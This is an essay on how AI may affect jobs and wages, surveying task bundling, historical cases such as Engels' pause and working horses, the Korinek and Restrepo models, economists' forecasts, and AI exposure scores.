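The main weakness of the bundling argument is that firms decide which tasks belong to which job, and AI can change which grouping makes sense. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that weighs the skill a broad job demands against the cost of handing work between narrow jobs. Suppose an engineer does both the calculations and the drawings for a project, because passing the work to someone else would leave an expensive person waiting. If AI does the calculations and a person only has to check them, the firm can hire someone cheaper to do the checking, and a little waiting matters less. But AI also shortens tasks, which favors broad jobs, because it costs less to have a skilled person do a short extra task than a long one.

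AI can therefore split jobs or merge them. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that it can do this without automating any task, by making it easier to pass on the background to a piece of work. He also finds that a strong bundle of tasks can protect a senior job while eliminating a junior one. If a law partner's tasks stay together because the partner now drafts contracts with AI, the firm may not need the junior lawyer who used to draft them.

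In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano also warned that the real threat to workers is unbundling, the splitting of jobs into separate tasks, rather than automation. If coordination becomes easy, AI would take most of the tasks and leave people with a small remainder that many others could do for less pay. He expects most careers to survive because thinking is bundled with social and physical work, but concedes that economists lack good research on which bundles will last. Direct evidence from real projects is also limited, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026).

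Customers can also stop needing the whole bundle of tasks a worker provides. Cash machines left bank tellers with enough other work to keep most of their jobs, but since the early 2000s customers have been able to pay in cheques and send money by phone, and teller employment has fallen steeply. Phones removed the reason to visit a branch, though they did the teller's job no better than cash machines did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, quotes the essayist David Oks, who concludes that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing things replaces the old one, and not when a machine takes over a task within it.

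### When automation raises or lowers the value of expertise

Autor argues that an occupation's pay depends on which of its tasks a machine takes over. The clearest example is two office occupations that he and Thompson compare. Forty years ago the two looked much alike because both consisted largely of routine tasks that a programmer could turn into explicit rules.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
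|---|---|---|
| What software took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
| What people still did | Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving | Counting and stocking shelves |
| Change in wages | +39% | −13% |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |

Software took over the easy part of the accounting clerk's job. Fewer people could do the harder work that remained, and those who could do it earned more. Inventory clerks lost the part of their work that took training, so many more people qualified for the job. This held wages down as employment grew.

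To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson examined 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialised the words in its description were, reasoning that people describe ordinary tasks in common words. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a large change compared with the usual differences between occupations), its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction. Losing tasks tended to lower both wages and employment, because there was less work to do.

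The same program can affect two people in one office differently. AI writes routine code, which is a minor chore for a senior engineer but a junior engineer's main marketable skill. Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers to gain as they concentrate on design, and entry-level pay to fall. In medicine, AI that diagnoses difficult conditions could lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, if the law lets nurse practitioners take on the work.

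The wage figures describe occupations, not people, so they can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose an office has ten clerks, five earning $30,000 and five earning $50,000, and software replaces the first five. Average pay rises from $40,000 to $50,000, though nobody has had a raise. Some of the accounting clerks' 39% rise may reflect this effect.

The framework also assumes that people keep some part of the job. Autor and Thompson discuss chess, where a person and a computer together were briefly stronger than either alone, until computers improved and the human partner no longer helped. They think customer service may be going the same way.

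### New work

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

The economists used an index that the Census Bureau keeps to classify people's answers about their occupation. It contains tens of thousands of job titles, and the Bureau updates it about every ten years. They compared successive editions to see when each title first appeared, and removed titles that only reworded an old one. The census does not report how many people hold each title, so they estimated this from the share of new titles within each broader occupation.

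The 60% figure is easy to misread because it includes new titles in old occupations. A nurse who specialises in a treatment invented in 1975 counts as new work, although there were nurses in 1940. Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America economists used the figure in April 2026 to argue against panic, saying that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. The index also records when officials recognised a title, which may be long after the work began. "Sommelier", for example, entered the official American lists only around 2010.

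The share of workers in newer specialities does not measure how many displaced workers found new jobs. About 48 million Americans were employed in 1940 and about 156 million in 2018. If 40% of the 2018 workers were in older specialities, that is 62 million people, more than the total employed in 1940. Much of the new work employed a growing population rather than replacing lost jobs.

The 60% also built up over 78 years. At a steady pace, about 11% of employment would move into new specialities every ten years. That may be enough if AI displaces workers slowly, but not if it displaces a quarter of them in a decade.

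Even so, the estimate supports the optimists on an important point. People in 1940 could not have listed the jobs of 2018, so our being unable to name the jobs of 2050 is not evidence that there will be none. Autor and Thompson use the term "lump of expertise" fallacy for the opposite assumption, that there is only so much new expertise for people to master.

However, new work now offsets less of the displacement than it used to. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this in a 2019 paper using the share of each industry's income that went to wages. After adjusting for price changes, they treated a fall in this share as a sign that machines were taking over tasks, and a rise as a sign that people were gaining new ones. Their estimates for the whole American economy, in percent of labour demand per year, were as follows.

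| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to automation | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Gained from new tasks | 0.47 | 0.35 |

New tasks offset almost all of the automation in the first period but only half of it in the second. A gap of 0.35% a year adds up to roughly 10% over thirty years. Rising output can make up for such a loss, and American employment grew over the period. The method is indirect, because the wage share may also fall for other reasons, such as weaker unions or more powerful employers. But Autor and his co-authors also found, using patents, that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while inventions that assist workers have not increased it more strongly.

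Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, which a displaced worker without a degree could often enter. Since then it has appeared mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Autor and Thompson accept that new expertise typically benefits people other than those whose skills have become obsolete, and that it may arrive too slowly to offset the losses.

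### Services that people want from people

According to Garicano's summary, the economist Alex Imas expects that when AI makes a wide range of office work cheap, customers will shift their spending towards what Imas calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer is paying for. Examples are teaching, nursing, therapy, restaurants and live performance.

The argument depends partly on people spending a smaller share of their money on food, and a larger share on other things, as they get richer. Imas thinks AI will make office work cheaper, as tractors did with food. Suppose a household spends $2,000 a month on things that machines can make and $1,000 on services from people. If AI halves the price of the machine-made things and the household buys the same amount, it saves $1,000, which it could use to double its spending on people's services.

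In experiments with Kristóf Madarász, Imas also found that people pay extra for something others cannot have. In later experiments with Graelin Mandel, he found that this premium falls by half if a machine made the object. Buyers evidently care whether a person or a machine made a scarce object, but they also seem to value scarcity for its own sake, since half the premium remains.

These experiments do not directly test how a labour market behaves. People who pay more for an exclusive handmade object may still want the cheapest tax return, and most travellers switched from human travel agents to websites. Imas's list of lasting jobs includes personal chefs, bespoke tailors and spiritual guides. Garicano asks what would happen to the hundreds of millions of people who are neither artisans nor caregivers, and expects more of them to stay in strongly bundled office jobs and in management.

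If a million displaced office workers moved into childcare and hospitality, human service would also become less scarce, and wages in those jobs could fall as they did for inventory clerks. If the members of the household in the example lose their own office jobs, they will not spend the savings on a personal chef. The relational sector can grow quickly only if the gains from AI reach enough people who want to buy its services.

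### Britain's wage stagnation

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the hardest historical case for the view that new technology benefits workers, because wages adjusted for prices barely rose between about 1790 and 1840. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's slums in the 1840s.

In a 2009 paper, Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He argues that the new technology required more machinery and buildings than the country had, so owners of capital earned high profits, which they reinvested. By the middle of the century there was enough capital, and wages began to rise in line with output. On this account workers did eventually benefit, but only after about 40 years, which is most of a working life.

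The Economist argues that the pause is a poor guide to AI. Wages grew at least as fast during it as in the previous fifty years, and the mix of occupations in Britain hardly changed until the 1850s. Machines were still rare, and all the steam engines in Britain in 1830 had a combined 160,000 horsepower or so, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. War and tariffs on imported grain also raised food prices, so the magazine blames workers' poverty more on politicians than on machines.

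Part of the disagreement is about how to adjust wages for prices. Suppose a mill worker's wage and the price of bread both rise by 10%, while the price of cloth falls by 10%. The wage then buys the same amount of bread as before but 22% more cloth, which is what the mill sells. Historians usually adjust wages for the prices of what workers buy, whereas The Economist prefers the average price of what the country produces, which makes wage growth look better. The Economist's measure is a fair way to judge whether employers kept an unfair share of the proceeds, but it doesn't show how much workers could buy with their wages.

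The Economist also points out that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Britain's population roughly tripled over the same period, so the increase mainly shows that more people had jobs, at low wages, not that displaced craftsmen did well. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, quoted by Autor and Thompson, write that factories wiped out handloom weavers and frame knitters "quite rapidly" after 1815.

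The newer work makes it less likely that early machines alone caused the pause in wage growth, but it also makes the earlier pattern less reassuring. The late economic historian Nicholas Crafts wrote that the Industrial Revolution was "not a template" for technology that raises productivity while labour's share of income falls significantly. If so, neither the pause nor the rise in wages after 1840 is a guide to how such a technology would affect wages. The Economist suggests watching for US output per person growing by more than 2.5% a year while real wages stay weak and profits jump, a combination that would not fit its own reading of the past.

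### Bargaining power

Other optimists accept that most American workers have done badly since the late 1970s but deny that technology was the main reason. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame policies that weakened unions, let the minimum wage lose value and tolerated high unemployment. They work at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group that publishes policy proposals on AI with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation.

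The disagreement is about how wages are set. In a competitive labour market, no employer can pay less than the going rate, so if computers make some workers less useful, their pay falls, and technology is the natural explanation for inequality. If employers have power over wages, two firms with the same machines can pay very differently, depending on how easily their workers can strike or leave for other work.

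Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence comes from the late 1990s. The internet was spreading and productivity growth sped up, yet workers did well because unemployment fell so low that employers had to compete for them. Over the longer run, Bivens and Zipperer find no link between faster productivity growth and higher unemployment or inequality. The mid-century boom that The Economist describes also fits their view, since many people changed occupation while unions were strong and jobs were plentiful.

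In a May webinar (Economic Policy Institute, 2026), Bivens and Zipperer still put their level of alarm about AI at "pretty low" and described it as one more technological shock until proven otherwise. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI. Unions have already won limits on surveillance and some protection against displacement, and Poydock and Sanders want Congress to make it easier to organise.

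The productivity record is weaker evidence than it looks, because productivity rises both when machines assist workers and when they replace them. If most past growth came from assistance, the average would show no harm even if replacement did considerable harm. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, which try to separate the two effects, are less reassuring for the years since 1987.

Technology can also change workers' bargaining power. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and switchboard operators lost much of that leverage once callers could dial for themselves. A union might have won the older operators severance pay or a transfer, which would have helped them a lot, but it could hardly have kept them at the switchboard for another twenty years. In their webinar, Bivens and Zipperer also considered what to do if they are wrong and AI devalues labour on an unprecedented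 scale. They proposed redistributing ownership of the AI and of the businesses that profit from it, since workers whom no employer needs have little to bargain with.

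## The case that AI breaks the earlier pattern

Economists who think AI will break the pattern generally accept that trucks, dial telephones and spreadsheets left plenty of work for people, because each could do only a few things. People moved into work that needed calculation, language and judgement after engines took over lifting and pulling, and they still had work that needed language and judgement after computers took over calculation. AI companies are now trying to build programs that can do every kind of mental work. If they succeed, displaced workers will be applying for jobs that the same programs can already do.

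In 1982, Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that "past experience cannot serve as a reliable guide" because earlier machines had replaced human muscle, while newer ones were doing the work of the human nervous system, in services as well as in factories. Timothy Taylor reprints the passage in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016).

For decades afterwards Leontief looked wrong. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, after rising from one business cycle to the next, but has generally stayed far below that peak since. In a 1983 text reposted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions. Much office work did not fit that description because nobody could write the instructions down. AI programs learn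 from examples and do not need written rules. This is the main reason to think that Leontief was early rather than mistaken, although any failed forecast can be defended that way.

### People as the horses

In his best-known comparison, Leontief likened people to the horses that trucks replaced. Many teamsters who had driven horse-drawn wagons could learn to drive trucks, but the horses could not.

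Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* explains why comparing workers with horses is uncomfortable. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. An economist in 1900 could have cited those sixty years as evidence that new machines did horses no harm, and accused anyone who worried of believing in a "lump of equine labor". That economist would have been wrong, because the population declined over the next sixty years.

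Britain had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Greenspun quotes in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (2008). Clark writes that there was always some wage low enough to keep every horse employed, but it would not have paid for the horse's feed.

Clark (2006), in a draft of *A Farewell to Alms*, argued that unskilled workers had gained more than anyone else from the Industrial Revolution. Owners of land and capital typically took at least half of all income before it, but normally take less than a quarter in modern industrial countries. Clark did not think machines had displaced people as they had horses, because horses offered only strength, while even an unskilled person could do many other things. But Clark saw nothing in this record to guarantee that growth would continue to benefit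 workers as much.

Rising output per worker doesn't guarantee that workers will keep their jobs. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that if you divide the harvest by the number of horses, horses seem to become more productive as tractors replace them.

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht objects to comparing workers with horses because horses basically had one job, whereas human labour goes into almost everything people buy. Demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money people spend went to anyone who made, shipped, designed or sold something, or who cleaned the building. That is very unlikely, but the analogy would still hold if demand fell only far enough that many people could not earn a living.

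Brynjolfsson and McAfee list other differences between people and horses. People want things from one another, such as hospitality, teaching and live sport, and they can own machines, vote or revolt. Leontief made the point about voting in 1979 ("human beings are not horses"). According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), he joked elsewhere that if horses could vote, they might have got money out of Congress.

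Only the first of these differences protects jobs. Owning machines or voting for benefits would give people an income without work, which did not happen after the truck or the dial telephone. Securing that income would also take a political effort that may fail. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's example of shared ownership is Alaska, whose oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014, far too little to live on. Leontief wanted shorter working hours, with public support for incomes. The factory week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then hardly changed through 1979.

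In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected people to keep large mental advantages for at least a decade, including common sense and skill at coming up with new ideas. That decade has passed, and this prediction has held up poorly. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, used to hire students and recent graduates for basic research. In an article reprinted by the Oman Observer in April 2026, she said she knew of nothing a college student could do for her team that Anthropic's Claude could not.

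### How a cheap machine limits wages

Clark's remark about feed contains the economic argument. Suppose a program can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $4, including the cost of checking it. The bookkeeper in the earlier example earns $5,000 for about 160 hours a month, or $31 an hour. A firm that keeps paying her $31 wastes $27 every hour, and a competitor that uses the program can undercut it. She can keep the job only if she accepts $4 an hour or less. If next year's program costs $2, the most anyone will pay her falls to $2.

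Weavers and telephone operators faced the same kind of wage ceiling and escaped it by changing occupation. The bookkeeper can do the same if she can retrain as a physiotherapist and no machine does physiotherapy for $4. The ceiling becomes a new kind of problem only when machines can do the work in every occupation she might enter.

Jobs need not run out under this argument, since anyone willing to work for $4 an hour can find an employer. But full-time work at that wage brings in $640 a month, which may not cover the rent, and a minimum wage above $4 would make the job illegal. Many people would probably stop looking for work, and so would not be counted as unemployed. Leontief wrote that even a drastic general wage cut would only temporarily stop firms from adopting machines, because the machines would keep improving.

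How bad $4 an hour would be depends on prices. If machines cut the price of everything the bookkeeper buys to a tenth of today's level, her $640 would buy what $6,400 buys now. Food and clothing might get that cheap, but rent might not, because machines cannot easily make more land where people want to live.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Economists often answer with the principle of comparative advantage, set out in 1817 by David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more cheaply. A machine that is keeping accounts cannot design drugs at the same time. Suppose machine time costs $4 an hour to supply, but drug companies will pay $40 for it. Nobody will then rent it to a bookkeeping firm for less, and the firm will go on paying a person $31. Benzell and Fradkin use the example of ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity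 Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's work. Even a far more capable being might trade with ants, because its time has better uses.

The reply is correct while machine time is scarce. But when an hour of it sells for $40 and costs $4 to supply, companies have a strong reason to build more data centres. As capacity grows, the extra hours go to less valuable work than the best drug projects, worth $20 an hour and then $10, and the price falls towards $4. Comparative advantage means there is always some wage at which it pays to hire a person, but that wage may be too low to live on, as it was for Clark's horses.

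A rough calculation suggests that computing power for AI is still scarce. Researchers estimate that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the capacity of the world's AI computers at about 10^22 in 2025. That equals 10,000 to 1 million brains, a tiny number beside the world's workforce. But a program may need far less computing than a brain does for the same task. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Computing power may therefore become plentiful for accounting work long before it does for plumbing.

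### Korinek's models

Anton Korinek has done more than most economists to work out what happens if machines can do everything. His simplest model is in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024):

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. L is the number of workers, and M is the machines that can do workers' jobs, measured by the number of workers they can replace. Adding L and M assumes that a machine can replace a person in any work, including physical work.

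In an invented example, A is 1, F is the square root of K × (L + M), and each worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

| | No machines | 300 machines | 300 machines and four times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary capital | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Wage per worker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Workers' share of output | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

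The machines double output but halve the wage, because a combined 400 workers and machines now share the buildings and tools that 100 workers had before. In this example, the wage recovers once the buildings and tools also grow fourfold, but the workers' share of output stays lower. Korinek proposes giving workers a small part of the fast-growing output.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model machines gradually taking over work, on a path that may end in artificial general intelligence (AGI). They divide all work into elementary tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Adding figures needs very little, and walking over rough ground needs a lot. Over time, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking.

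As machines take over more tasks, wages rise at first, because the economy still needs the remaining tasks that only people can do. Later there are too few of these tasks for all the workers. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by roughly 85% as that share rises from 83% to 91%. Wage growth in such an economy would accelerate until shortly before the collapse, so good wage figures today do not rule out this path.

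In Korinek and Suh's model, if the human brain limits how complex a task can be, machines eventually pass that limit and wages collapse in the long run, however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of office automation that stops short of the hardest tasks. In that simulation, wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up.

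The simulations reach full automation in either five or 20 years. Both figures come from Geoffrey Hinton, whose forecast about radiologists was wrong, so they are not evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author, assumes that machines can do any work people do, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

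In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work. Ricardo's principle might suggest that people could keep some of it to themselves, but their output would stay fixed while everything else grew. It would then pay to put machines on that work as well. People may keep some supplementary work, but the ceiling applies there too:

highest possible wage = output from one unit of computing × units needed to do the person's work

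If it takes 1,000 units of computing to replace an hour of a cook's time, and each unit could produce 2 cents' worth of something else, nobody will pay the cook more than $20 an hour. This ceiling on wages does not fall to zero, because Restrepo assumes that programs eventually stop becoming more efficient. But output keeps growing with the supply of computing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

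Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If such a zone raised total output, a competitive economy would already have one. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with the machines for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both. The proof also covers only total wages, so particular workers can lose a great deal.

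Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee. Their 85% fall takes wages back to what workers would earn if machines did nothing. The "before" in Restrepo's guarantee is also an economy without computing. Computers already contribute to today's wages, so wages could fall a long way without contradicting him.

How workers fare during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If a shortage of computing holds it back, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly and workers have time to move. If computing is plentiful and firms lack only good enough programs, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when a program becomes able to do the last task that required it.

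### New tasks, and what would have to stay human

New work kept people employed in the past partly because the old machines could not do it. A comptometer, for example, could do arithmetic but could not type. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only combine old elementary tasks in new ways. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing requests for AI programs. It consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. If a machine can already do each of these tasks, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

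This holds only if a machine that can do each task in a job can also do the whole job. Garicano's concept of strong bundles is a reason to doubt that, at least for a time, because much of a job's value can come from how one task informs another.

The argument would fail in the long run only if some work stayed human and grew in value with the economy, as physical work might. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes Restrepo's assumption that every kind of task takes about the same amount of computing to automate. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing, people keep doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a share of income.

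*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what machines produce and accept liability for it, so the economy would still need human workers. This is convincing as long as AI cannot reliably check AI. The need for people to accept liability can last longer because it depends on law, but a company needs fewer people to sign off on work than it once needed to do it.

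Some customers may simply want a person. Restrepo argues that enough computing makes up for the missing human touch. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired, or deny a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. The example of the child is persuasive, but the argument is weaker for a funeral or a football match, where nobody is looking for the most efficient performance. If people specifically want a human, no amount of computing can supply one, and Restrepo's first assumption is false for that work. If customers still have incomes, wages for that work could then rise with them.

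Finally, a country could reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages keep rising even after machines can do all work, but the country produces less than it could.

### Who expects it

Dario Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% is the best-known forecast of mass unemployment. The lower figure is about the level of 1982. Amodei has also said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, and Elon Musk expects work to become "optional". Amodei's figure does not depend on the wage-ceiling argument, because four in five people in the labour force would still have jobs at 20% unemployment, and a fast enough change in office work could raise unemployment to that level without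 AGI.

All three men have a financial interest in AI. A program that can replace half of a firm's junior staff is worth far more to investors than one that makes them slightly faster. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and many of their employees stood to become very rich, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. The men also have a reason to avoid warning of mass unemployment, since it invites regulation and public anger. Economists have ties to the industry too. Restrepo has sat on an Anthropic advisory council since May 2025, and Korinek is working at the company while on leave. Readers can check the economists' algebra, so any bias is more likely to lie in the assumption that AI will one day do everything.

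On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised it with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of the AI research group METR, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures.

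In a four-sentence statement, the signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mentioned "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and large gains in living standards as an opportunity. They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. They gave no probabilities, made no forecast of unemployment or wages, and proposed no specific policy. As Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) notes, this vagueness helped them attract people with views as different as Paul Krugman's and Tyler Cowen's.

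Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but told Guggenheim it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the statement's call for policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

Signatories do not necessarily accept the horse analogy. Acemoglu signed because he thinks developers can still choose to build AI that helps workers. He told Guggenheim that Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs was unrealistic, but that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. Guggenheim's summary reported this as a likely displacement of 10% of jobs, which is a stronger claim because firms do not automate everything they could.

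The most detailed survey supports neither Amodei's view nor the view that little will change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

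Even in that scenario, the median economist expected unemployment of only about 6%. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the near-total replacement of working horses. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with machines that do nearly everything better than people, unless these economists expect customers, laws or high costs to keep people in work. They were very uncertain, and gave a range of 45.5% to 61% for the share in 2050.

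Economists are more worried about pay than about unemployment. Chicago Booth Review reports that few economists in the Clark Center's May 2026 poll expected a substantial rise in unemployment. But more than half of the panel agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers over ten years, and only 13% disagreed.

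## How many jobs AI reaches at once, and how fast

The truck and the dial telephone took decades to spread and had little effect on most other occupations. If AI reaches many occupations at once, or spreads much faster, the jobs that displaced workers turn to may be shrinking too. Economists measure how widely AI could affect work using exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. A high score means that AI could technically help with the work, but it doesn't predict job loss.

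### How a list of tasks becomes a score

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations and their tasks. Most later work builds on the scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if neither would be enough. GPT-4 rated every task, and people who had reviewed OpenAI's models rated a large sample of tasks and activities. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that these people came from a narrow range of jobs and mostly did not know which occupation they were rating.

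An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. The bookkeeper from the earlier examples has four tasks and spends 16 hours on each set of accounts. The ratings and hours below are invented, apart from the 8 hours of data entry.

| Task | Could AI halve the time? | Score | Weight | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering figures | Only with software linked to the ledger | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
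| Reconciling accounts | Only with software linked to the ledger | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Chasing missing receipts | Yes, a chatbot can write the reminders | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explaining the results to the client | No | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The weighted scores add up to 3 and the weights to 7, so the bookkeeper's exposure is 3/7, or 43%. Some researchers don't weight the tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) takes the plain average of an occupation's task scores, which would put the bookkeeper at 50%.

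Neither figure is the share of the job that AI could take over. If somebody builds the ledger software, 13 of the 16 hours would take half as long, saving 6.5 hours per set. Whether bookkeepers then lose their jobs depends on how many more accounts clients order and how easily the firm can separate the tasks, as in the earlier examples.

### Why the counts disagree

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on counting tasks that need extra software as half exposed. In the human ratings, it falls to 3% if those tasks count as unexposed and rises to 49% if they count as fully exposed. The bookkeeper's score rises from 14% to 71% between the same two assumptions.

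Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, redid the ratings with seven newer AI models, which also read relevant news and research and a description of each occupation's working conditions. They estimate that 39 million American workers, or 29.9%, are in occupations more than half exposed, or 30.1 million (23%) when the ratings are adjusted towards actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The same calculation with GPT-4's original ratings gives 36.2 million, or 27.7%. That original count ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million workers, roughly 4% to 57%, depending on how much credit is given for tasks that need extra software. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the question is how far to count software that does not yet exist.

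The worker counts can change sharply because an occupation's whole workforce enters or leaves the count when its score crosses 50%. In one comparison, giving the models the background material lowered the scores of 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, to below 50%.

Scores for single occupations can change a lot. The score for court reporters fell from 96% under the 2023 ratings to 21%, while the score for market research analysts rose from 50% to 89%. This is partly because AI itself has changed. Mouchel and colleagues instructed their models to assume an assistant that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own account, so some tasks that needed special software in 2023 no longer do. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, and all seven rated far fewer as dependent on extra software.

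The choice of rater also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 instructions and produced average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used different instructions with three current models and got similar averages of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6. The gap in the replication probably comes more from how the models interpreted instructions written around GPT-4 than from how they rated the work itself.

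Other measures are based on patent texts or surveys of the abilities a job needs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven such measures. Lund and colleagues also cite research showing that scores from the past decade are only weakly correlated, with some pairs negatively correlated. Calling a job "highly exposed" therefore means little without naming the measure.

### Counting what people actually use AI for

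Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, proposed a different measure in 2026. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks get full weight if Claude carries them out automatically and half if it assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

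Suppose bookkeepers use Claude to draft reminders about receipts, which they then edit, and for little else. The reminders take one hour in 16, which gets half weight, so the score is 3%. If firms then have Claude enter the figures from receipts automatically, 8 more of the 16 hours get full weight and the score jumps to 53%. The measure moves in steps as each large task passes the threshold, though the people doing the job may notice a gradual change.

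Computing and mathematical occupations are 94% exposed on the theoretical measure, but Claude covered only 33% of their tasks. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and zero for 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports that only 67 of the 756 occupations in Anthropic's data scored above 30%.

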